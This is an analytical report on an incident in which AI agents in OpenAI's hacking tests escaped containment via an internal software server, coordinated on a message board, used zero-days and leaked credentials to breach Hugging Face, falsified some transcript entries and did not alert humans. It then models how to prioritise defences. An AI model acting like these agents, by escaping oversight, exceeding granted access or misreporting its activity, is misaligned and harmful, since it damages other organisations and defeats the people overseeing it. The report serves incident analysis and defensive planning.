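OpenAI kept the agents off the internet but let them download software from an internal server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server could reach the internet, and many workloads shared one login to it. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents replied, and the agents began using the server as a message board.

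By 26 May, agents had used the server to reach the internet, and on 26 June they made themselves administrators of the server. Their heavy use crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI then removed the shared login and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

| Date | Step | Type of weakness | Grade |
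|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents exchange messages through the server | Login shared by many workloads | Ordinary |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | Software flaw, possibly already known | Ordinary or expert |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators of the server | Zero-day | Expert |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board | Server accepts some requests without a login | Ordinary |
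| 8–9 July | Agents get past the rebuilt server to the internet | Zero-day | Expert |
| 9 July | Agents take over an outside customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and use it as a base | Application open to anyone | Mostly ordinary |
| 10 July | Agents find 14 working Hugging Face credentials | Credentials left on the public internet | Ordinary |
| 11 July | Agents read secrets from a Hugging Face server, then run commands on it | Two zero-days | Expert |
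| 11–13 July | Agents spread to other servers, private code and the staff messaging system | Broad permissions | Mostly ordinary |
| 13 July | Agents become administrators of OpenAI's rebuilt server | Zero-day | Expert |
| 19 July | Agents take over a group of OpenAI's research servers | Known flaw not yet patched; keys left readable | Mostly ordinary |

No step in the July attack was beyond human ability, but the agents needed expert skill both to get out of OpenAI's test and to get into Hugging Face's servers. Once through, they relied more on ordinary weaknesses. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack very sophisticated and notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. OpenAI may have found some of these through its own search after the attack.

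The scale of the attack was more unusual than any single step. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the week of the breach, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Within hours of one agent showing that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents already active on the board that were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents eventually ran commands on 41 of the company's data-processing servers. Less than 13 hours after gaining access to the first of those servers, they had administrator-level control of several groups of servers.

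Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in an attack that ran over a weekend, or about one every ten seconds if spread evenly over 48 hours. A few dozen people could keep up that pace, but it would be hard to find 700 people willing to join a break-in without anyone recruiting or paying them.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff had to use an open-weight model instead.

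Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether any of its data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its agents' activity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

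### The chances to stop it

People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem about six weeks before the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI does not say why. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off hacking alerts, which would make a real escape unusually easy to dismiss.

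The crash on 4 July gave OpenAI another chance. This time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They treated it as a security fault and quickly and competently closed the flaw, rebuilt the server and told JFrog. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about it or understand what it meant. The tests resumed with tens of thousands of agents two days after the investigation began.

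This differs from the committee's vote in *AI 2027*. By OpenAI's account, no one with the authority to stop the tests had all the facts. OpenAI's problem was the more common one of teams not sharing information, which a more cautious committee would not have solved. A rule that any unauthorised contact between agents must be reported to a named person might have solved it.

OpenAI also had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they were bound to do well on it. An alert also helps only if staff respond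 to it well, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI now tells staff to pause a test if they cannot clear a severe alert within 30 minutes.

The company seems to have been unsure how much to concede. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says they "should have".

The agents also did not report one another. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some saw no way to alert anyone. Bunn and Sagan's warning against relying on colleagues to report one another seems to apply at least as strongly to copies of an AI model. Still, a channel for reporting problems would have cost OpenAI very little.

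Hugging Face had gaps as well. The 14 credentials belonged to its users but were in a public dataset on its platform. After the breach, it improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that it had responded more slowly at weekends.

### Which steps the breach depended on

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to test runs that began on or after 7 July, the date of the restart, so without the restart there would have been no breach that weekend. A delay might also have prevented a later breach, but only if somebody had used the time to find out what the message board was for.

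OpenAI had removed the shared login, the most obvious ordinary weakness on the list, before the July breach. The agents found another way to communicate and a different flaw to get out, as attackers do in the cost example above when a company fixes its passwords. The login may have mattered earlier, because the research model was still in training while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for improvising such channels.

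The agents needed internet access to reach Hugging Face, and they got it through the server. OpenAI presents the server's unknown flaws as the cause, but the decision to let untrusted agents use a server connected to the internet is an equally good candidate. The flaws would have been far less useful to the agents if the server had had no internet connection. The agents might then have looked for another way out, since some had reached the internet in May through a separate service that OpenAI provided for web access.

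These agents probably needed the exposed credentials. They tried to open their own accounts at Hugging Face, but the site rejected some of them as bots, and OpenAI has seen no sign that any succeeded. A human attacker could have signed up for an account. But cancelling those 14 credentials might not have delayed the agents for long, because agents in an unrelated experiment in May had found six others.

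Both reports establish that the agents got into Hugging Face's servers through flaws in how it processed datasets. Even without patching these flaws, the company could have limited what an intruder could do next, and there is some direct evidence that such limits work. One agent took over a data-processing server and tried to use that server's credentials to read secrets from the wider system, but it was denied access and learned little beyond the details of that one machine. Others got much further because they found credentials with broader permissions. This suggests that narrower permissions throughout would have made the breach a minor incident.

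It is less clear whether the agents needed one another. A single agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first flaw there, so a lone agent might have got in. But it probably looked for credentials because another agent had asked for them on the board, and different agents then took the attack further. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others.

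Removing the unsolved tasks would have taken away most, but not all, of the agents' reason to cheat. The first attempts to get out, in May, came from agents with mundane jobs, such as completing a spreadsheet whose links they could not open. A large training programme will always have some broken tasks.

The number of agents makes it risky to rely on any single fix. Suppose OpenAI had closed one of these routes, and each of 700 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way round. The chance that at least one would succeed is

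1 − 0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50, or 50%.

The true figure would be lower if copies of the same model tend to miss the same things, and higher if they share what they learn, as these copies did.

### What outsiders could check

Hugging Face's account independently supports OpenAI's on how the agents got in and spread, but no independent account confirms what OpenAI says happened inside the company before the breach.

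Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their report runs to 91 pages against OpenAI's 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but it covers a much shorter period. Almost everything they read dated from 7 to 13 July. The seven questions OpenAI had agreed to did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how the company handled its own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

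By the last visit, they had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments.

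The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the claims about motives are less so. The evidence for the missed warnings of May, June and July is OpenAI's own account. The company is unlikely to have invented a story that reflects so badly on it, but it may have left things out. OpenAI does not explain what the team that noticed the problem in late May did next, or who decided to restart the tests. A reader commenting on a forum version of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that US investigators get after a plane crash, required by law if necessary.

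### Familiar methods, unfamiliar attacker

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" but greatly increase what an attacker can do. It still recommends limited permissions, isolation and strong authentication, but now with several independent safeguards for each purpose, because agents may defeat any one of them. The evidence supports this, although OpenAI overstates the defenses when it says the agents beat "hardened production environments", since some of the entry points were unprotected.

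Elastic, which sells tools for detecting intrusions, goes further and calls the path through Hugging Face "familiar". That fairly describes the order of events, in which an intruder takes over one server, collects credentials and moves on to others, but it leaves out the zero-days the agents used to reach the first server.

Wijk and colleagues write mostly about motive and coordination because their agreed questions steered them toward those topics, so their emphasis is not evidence that security mattered less. But OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

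Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot", and it is justified because agents that were only trying to score well on a test took over parts of two companies' systems. The claim that this might be the last warning is a forecast about future agents, which a single incident cannot confirm or refute.

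These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different parts of a threat model. OpenAI and Elastic describe the attack route, and a planner who had studied past breaches would have anticipated nearly every type of weakness on it. Breach records would have been little help in anticipating the attacker, which is what the investigators describe, because those records are full of criminals and spies and contain nothing like several hundred copies of a company's own model trying to cheat on a test.

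## Deciding what to defend first

A planner who expects familiar weaknesses and an unfamiliar attacker in the same incident has to cover both from one budget. To divide it, the planner needs to write down four things: what the organisation must not lose, the ways that loss could happen, the chance of each happening within a year, and how much each safeguard would change that chance.

The list of things not to lose should be short. For an AI developer, it might consist of the model weights, the integrity of the training data and the ability to shut a model down. The list of ways to lose them should be longer and include access that people grant on purpose, because most of the takeover scenarios start with such access. The probability estimates will be rough even after every correction to the base rates, so a range is better than a single number.

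### Adding up the routes

The figures in this example are invented. A developer wants to stop anyone copying its model weights, and there are four independent routes to them. The yearly chance of success is 10% for a contractor's login, 6% for an unpatched flaw, 2% for an insider and 1% for a zero-day. The weights are safe only if all four routes fail, so the chance of losing them is

1 − 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.179, or 17.9%.

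Now suppose AI makes zero-days so much easier to find that the chance of a theft by the last route rises from 1% to 20%. The table gives the total chance of a theft before and after that change.

| What the developer does | Zero-day route at 1% | Zero-day route at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9% | 33.7% |
| Halves the three ordinary routes | 9.7% | 27.0% |
| Halves the zero-day route | 17.5% | 25.4% |
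| Removes the zero-day route | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| Halves all four routes | 9.2% | 17.9% |

If the zero-day route has a 1% probability, even a perfect defence against it would barely reduce the total risk, while ordinary measures would cut that risk nearly in half. If the probability is 20%, halving it reduces the total risk slightly more than halving the other three routes combined.

The order changes somewhere in between. If z is the chance that the zero-day route works, the developer keeps its weights with probability 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 × (1 − z) after halving the ordinary routes, and 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.98 × (1 − z/2) after halving the zero-day route. The two are equal when

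0.9123 × (1 − z) = 0.8291 × (1 − z/2),

which gives z = 0.0832 ÷ 0.4978 ≈ 0.167, or about 17%. That is close to the sum of the three ordinary chances, 18%, as one would expect. A developer that can afford to halve only one route should pick the likeliest, so in that case the zero-day route takes first place as soon as it passes 10%.

Cost can reverse the order again. At 20%, halving the ordinary routes lowers the total by 6.7 percentage points, and halving the zero-day route lowers it by 8.3. If the ordinary measures cost $1 million and the zero-day measures cost $3 million, the ordinary ones still reduce the risk more than twice as much per dollar. The order also depends on the size of the loss. Suppose each route leads to a separate loss, and an attacker who uses the zero-day would do L times as much harm as one who uses an ordinary route. At the original 1%, halving the zero-day route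 reduces expected harm by 0.005 × L and halving the ordinary routes reduces it by 0.09, so the zero-day deserves priority if L is above 18. A spy service that takes the weights might well do 18 times the harm of a forum member who only wants to try the model.

Few planners will know whether their own z is 5% or 30%. The last row of the table is useful to them because it doesn't depend on the answer. A barrier between the point of entry and the weights that stops half of all intruders, however they got in, halves the probability of each route. With the zero-day route at 20%, the barrier brings the total back to 17.9%, the same as before AI made zero-days easier.

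### Steps that must all succeed

Routes are alternatives, and closing one leaves the others open. The steps within a route all have to succeed, so their chances multiply. Take an invented takeover with a 50% chance that an AI agent gets hold of a login it should not have, a 60% chance that it then reaches the training systems, a 70% chance that it manages to build a secretly loyal successor, and an 80% chance that nobody acts on the warning signs in time:

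0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.168, or 16.8%.

Halving any one of these figures halves the total, to 8.4%, and halving all four would bring it down to about 1%. Nobody knows how to halve the third, which is for the only step that requires beyond-human ability. Halving the first requires better control of credentials, and halving the last requires a rule about who must respond to an alert. A scenario that depends on a beyond-human ability can therefore still be easy to interrupt.

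This works only where the step has no easy substitute. If an agent that fails to get a login can usually find another way in, better passwords might lower the first figure from 50% to 40% instead of 25%, and the total would fall only to 13.4%. Ordinary safeguards should also go as early in the chain as possible. A control on logins is most likely to work while the AI is still no more capable than a skilled team, and might do nothing against the successor.

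### Three views of what comes first

People who would start with the basics can cite nearly every case in the incident record. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals to governments, supports part of their case. It lists decades-old problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and too little money for maintenance and recovery. It also describes a "defender's window" in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. If the window is short, defenders should spend it closing gaps they already understand. In its technical report on the July breach, OpenAI adds that groups of agents may find a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system.

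The argument for starting with novel threats is that companies already have reasons to buy ordinary security. A company that loses customer records faces lawsuits, ransom demands and higher insurance premiums, and a large industry sells protection against such losses. No customer pays for protection against an AI that builds a loyal successor, and the harm would fall on everybody. By this argument, governments and charities should spend any additional money on the novel threats.

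Companies have underinvested in basic security, though, as the attack on Change Healthcare showed, partly because each counts only its own losses. The argument is persuasive for a foundation choosing which research to fund, but much less so for a developer deciding whether to fix its contractors' logins, because only the developer can fix them.

A better argument for working on novel threats now is that defenses may take years to develop. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July breach, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She said agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they are still inclined to cheat, they will look hard for holes. Research into why models are inclined to cheat may take years to pay off, so starting it only after the holes are closed would be too late. The same reasoning applies to any threat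 that takes a long time to prepare for, whether or not it is likely this year.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience first in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore favour measures that would help in many possible futures, such as stronger defences at the places an attack would hit, better incident reporting and wider technical expertise. They also think it is a mistake to rely on models refusing harmful requests. A model asked to write a marketing email lacks the context to determine whether the email is for phishing, while mail filters and browsers on the receiving end have a better chance of detecting it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few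 companies, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few systems.

Resilience reduces the harm even from routes nobody has thought of, which route-by-route defences can't do. A hospital that can process claims on paper for a month is better off whether criminals, spies or stray AI agents took down its supplier. But resilience does little against harms that leave nobody to recover, and much of the essay's case depends on change being slow. Within months, AI systems went from failing the AI Security Institute's hardest network test to passing it every time. As Narayanan and Kapoor insist, the speed at which AI improves is separate from the speed at which it spreads through the economy, but an attacker can use a new capability before the rest of the economy adopts it.

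The three views lead to different advice mainly because they suit different organizations. A developer controls its own logins and its own training, a foundation can pay for research that no company would, and a government can make hospitals and power grids easier to repair. The main conflict is over scarce staff, since the engineers who could narrow an agent's permissions are often the same ones who could study its motives.

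### Safeguards that work against both

Some safeguards are worth having whichever view is right, because they limit what attackers can do however they got in. One is *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. Another is *separation*, which means keeping systems apart so that an intruder in one cannot reach the next.

| Safeguard | Against an ordinary weakness | Against a novel capability | What gets past it |
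|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A contractor's stolen login opens very little | A new flaw yields one server and not the whole system | Someone whose job requires the weights |
| Separation | An infected laptop cannot reach the weights | An escaping agent needs a further flaw at each wall | A shared service that touches both sides |
| Short-lived credentials | A token left in old code no longer works | Agents have fewer keys to collect and pass on | An attacker who finishes within minutes |
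| Two-person approval | One dishonest employee cannot act alone | An AI cannot grant itself access | Two approvers who trust the same bad advice |
| Purchase screening | A false licence fails | AI-designed sequences raise an alarm, if the software is current | Material the attacker already has |
| Duty to act on alerts | Nobody can wave an alarm away | A new method may still leave familiar traces | An attack that sets off no alarm |

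The July breach gives some support to the first two rows, because narrow permissions stopped one agent at a single Hugging Face server. Anthropic adopted several of the same measures before it had suffered such an incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its security team persuaded the company in early April to put hardening ahead of other work, including research where necessary. The company cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and retired shared internal services. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

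Two-person approval needs care when a reviewer is an AI. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, only 1% (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both. If both reviewers are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, they may together miss nearly the full 10%, in which case the second review adds almost no protection.

All six safeguards share some gaps. They protect an organisation's own systems, so they cannot stop somebody else from running an open-weight model without restrictions. They also do little about access that an organisation has decided to grant, such as Agent-4's, or about slow scenarios, such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which nobody breaks a rule. Those slow scenarios require decisions about how much to rely on AI, which are outside the scope of any access policy.

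### OpenAI's remedies after July

The plan OpenAI published in August has four parts: security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Much of the first part consists of separation and least privilege. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections to an approved list and barring high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service. Untrusted code must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network control, so that a single flaw is no longer enough for it to get out.

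The incident-response part deals with the failure to act on the alert of 27 June. OpenAI is writing down who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart, and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. It is also working on a mechanism to end a test automatically if the staff alerted do not answer, for example at night.

One of the most promising remedies is also among the cheapest. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products instead of the bare research setup. In the earlier illustration of 700 agents, dividing each one's chance of finding a way round by a hundred lowers the probability that any of them succeeds from about 50% to

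1 − 0.99999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

Instructions do nothing against a model that has decided to ignore them, but a developer can add them in an afternoon.

OpenAI also said, on 18 August, that it was pausing some work on its models, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By early September, Nolan (2026) had reported in Fortune that both companies stopped some training over the summer, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks.

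Later announcements give some idea of the progress. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described using the company's strongest models to attack the rebuilt boundaries. Their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that by November training ran without an internet connection, that work stopped automatically if monitoring detected a model online, and that staff could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. An agent as fast as the one that attacked Perplexity could send about 2,100 requests in that time, but a 35-second delay is a great improvement on the days that one test kept running after the first alert.

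Cotra's criticism applies to the containment part of this plan, and the October findings support it, since strong models kept finding weaknesses in barriers that OpenAI had just rebuilt. OpenAI does not dispute this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the company's view in November that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The alignment part of the plan responds to her criticism, but it is the least specific part. OpenAI promises more safety training, better detection of cheating and thresholds for intervening during training, but its August report does not specify the thresholds.

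Another objection is that outsiders cannot check much of this. The August plan's list of "changes made" includes several measures that OpenAI was still developing. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy institute's analysis, notes that no federal rule requires companies to report on internal models or incidents. It also cites press reports that somebody had warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to an incident like this one. If those reports are right, the company needed a better way to act on warnings as much as it needed stronger containment.

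### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's decision in November was different because it took time as well as money. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that developers must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did this to improve the security of the model weights and the model's alignment.

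*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens indefinitely in the preceding months. Over six weeks, 100 people do about eleven and a half person-years of work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next.

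Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. In this respect Anthropic acted as a planner should when a loss may be irreversible, by taking precautions before it happened. Both aims also suit a planner who is unsure which kind of threat is greater. Better security for the weights helps against both an attack through a contractor's login and a spy with a zero-day, and alignment addresses a model's motives, which security cannot change.

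Critics doubt that the delay helps much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that, in his group's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, largely because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, pushing back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

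Amodei anticipates some of this, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time but far from all. He and Lifland are partly measuring different things, since a company can lose its lead to a delay that barely affects when dangerous abilities arrive. The forecasts also leave out what Anthropic's staff achieve during the delay. The median organisation takes about six weeks to finish fixing a flaw that attackers are known to use, so the delay is long enough for some real repairs but not for rebuilding a company's security.

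Lifland's deeper objection is that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for the superintelligence it is racing to build. If they are right, no division of the budget between passwords and zero-days will be enough, and the most important safeguard is not to train the next model yet. The procedure can account for that view by adding "the next model is much more capable" to the list of factors that make every route more likely, but it can't be used to estimate how likely that factor is.

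Others question whether the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose roughly 7% at the opening after the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a serious sacrifice. Anthropic could answer the doubt by publishing the requirements it set itself for starting training and whether it met them in January.

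### How priorities go wrong

The most common mistake is to defend only against the last incident. OpenAI's August plan concentrates on research infrastructure because that is where the agents got out. At the end of September, the company found a recorder behind a television, a threat that sandboxes do not address. Anthropic's April drive also left a gap. It hardened the company's own systems, but Anthropic admits that it missed tests, "and third-party evaluations above all". That summer, its models reached real systems from a contractor's misconfigured test, where its staff had been relying on a single layer of defence. A planner can check for this mistake by tracing each new safeguard to the event that prompted it. If nearly all of them come from one event, or if the list of routes contains only those already used against the organisation, the list needs more work.

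Another mistake is to produce documents in place of tests. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The documentation is meant to resemble the evidence-based arguments that airlines and nuclear plants must produce, though OpenAI concedes that it is harder to argue as rigorously about AI. Writing such a document can force people to notice a gap, but it can also become routine form-filling. Its value depends on whether it records attempts to defeat the safeguards, like the ones OpenAI's own models made in October, and what failed.

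A safety process has probably become mere paperwork if its documents have never delayed a project and its tests have never failed. A rising share of dismissed alarms is another sign. In the spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its staff could check them. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training. The company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the tasks, so the monitors were finding real problems and the weak point was the human review of the flags. Rechecking a random sample of dismissed flags every month would show whether reviewers are still judging them properly.

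Attackers also change routes once a defender closes one, and a planner who counts only blocked attacks may mistake this for success. OpenAI's timeline shows how quickly this can happen. Its rebuilt software server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. Three attempts to reach the internet through it failed that afternoon, and anyone watching only that route would have concluded that the repair had worked. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, an agent got out another way. The failed attempts were a sign that something inside was still trying to reach the internet. If such attempts suddenly stop, responders should find out whether the attacker gave up or got in somewhere else before they close the case.
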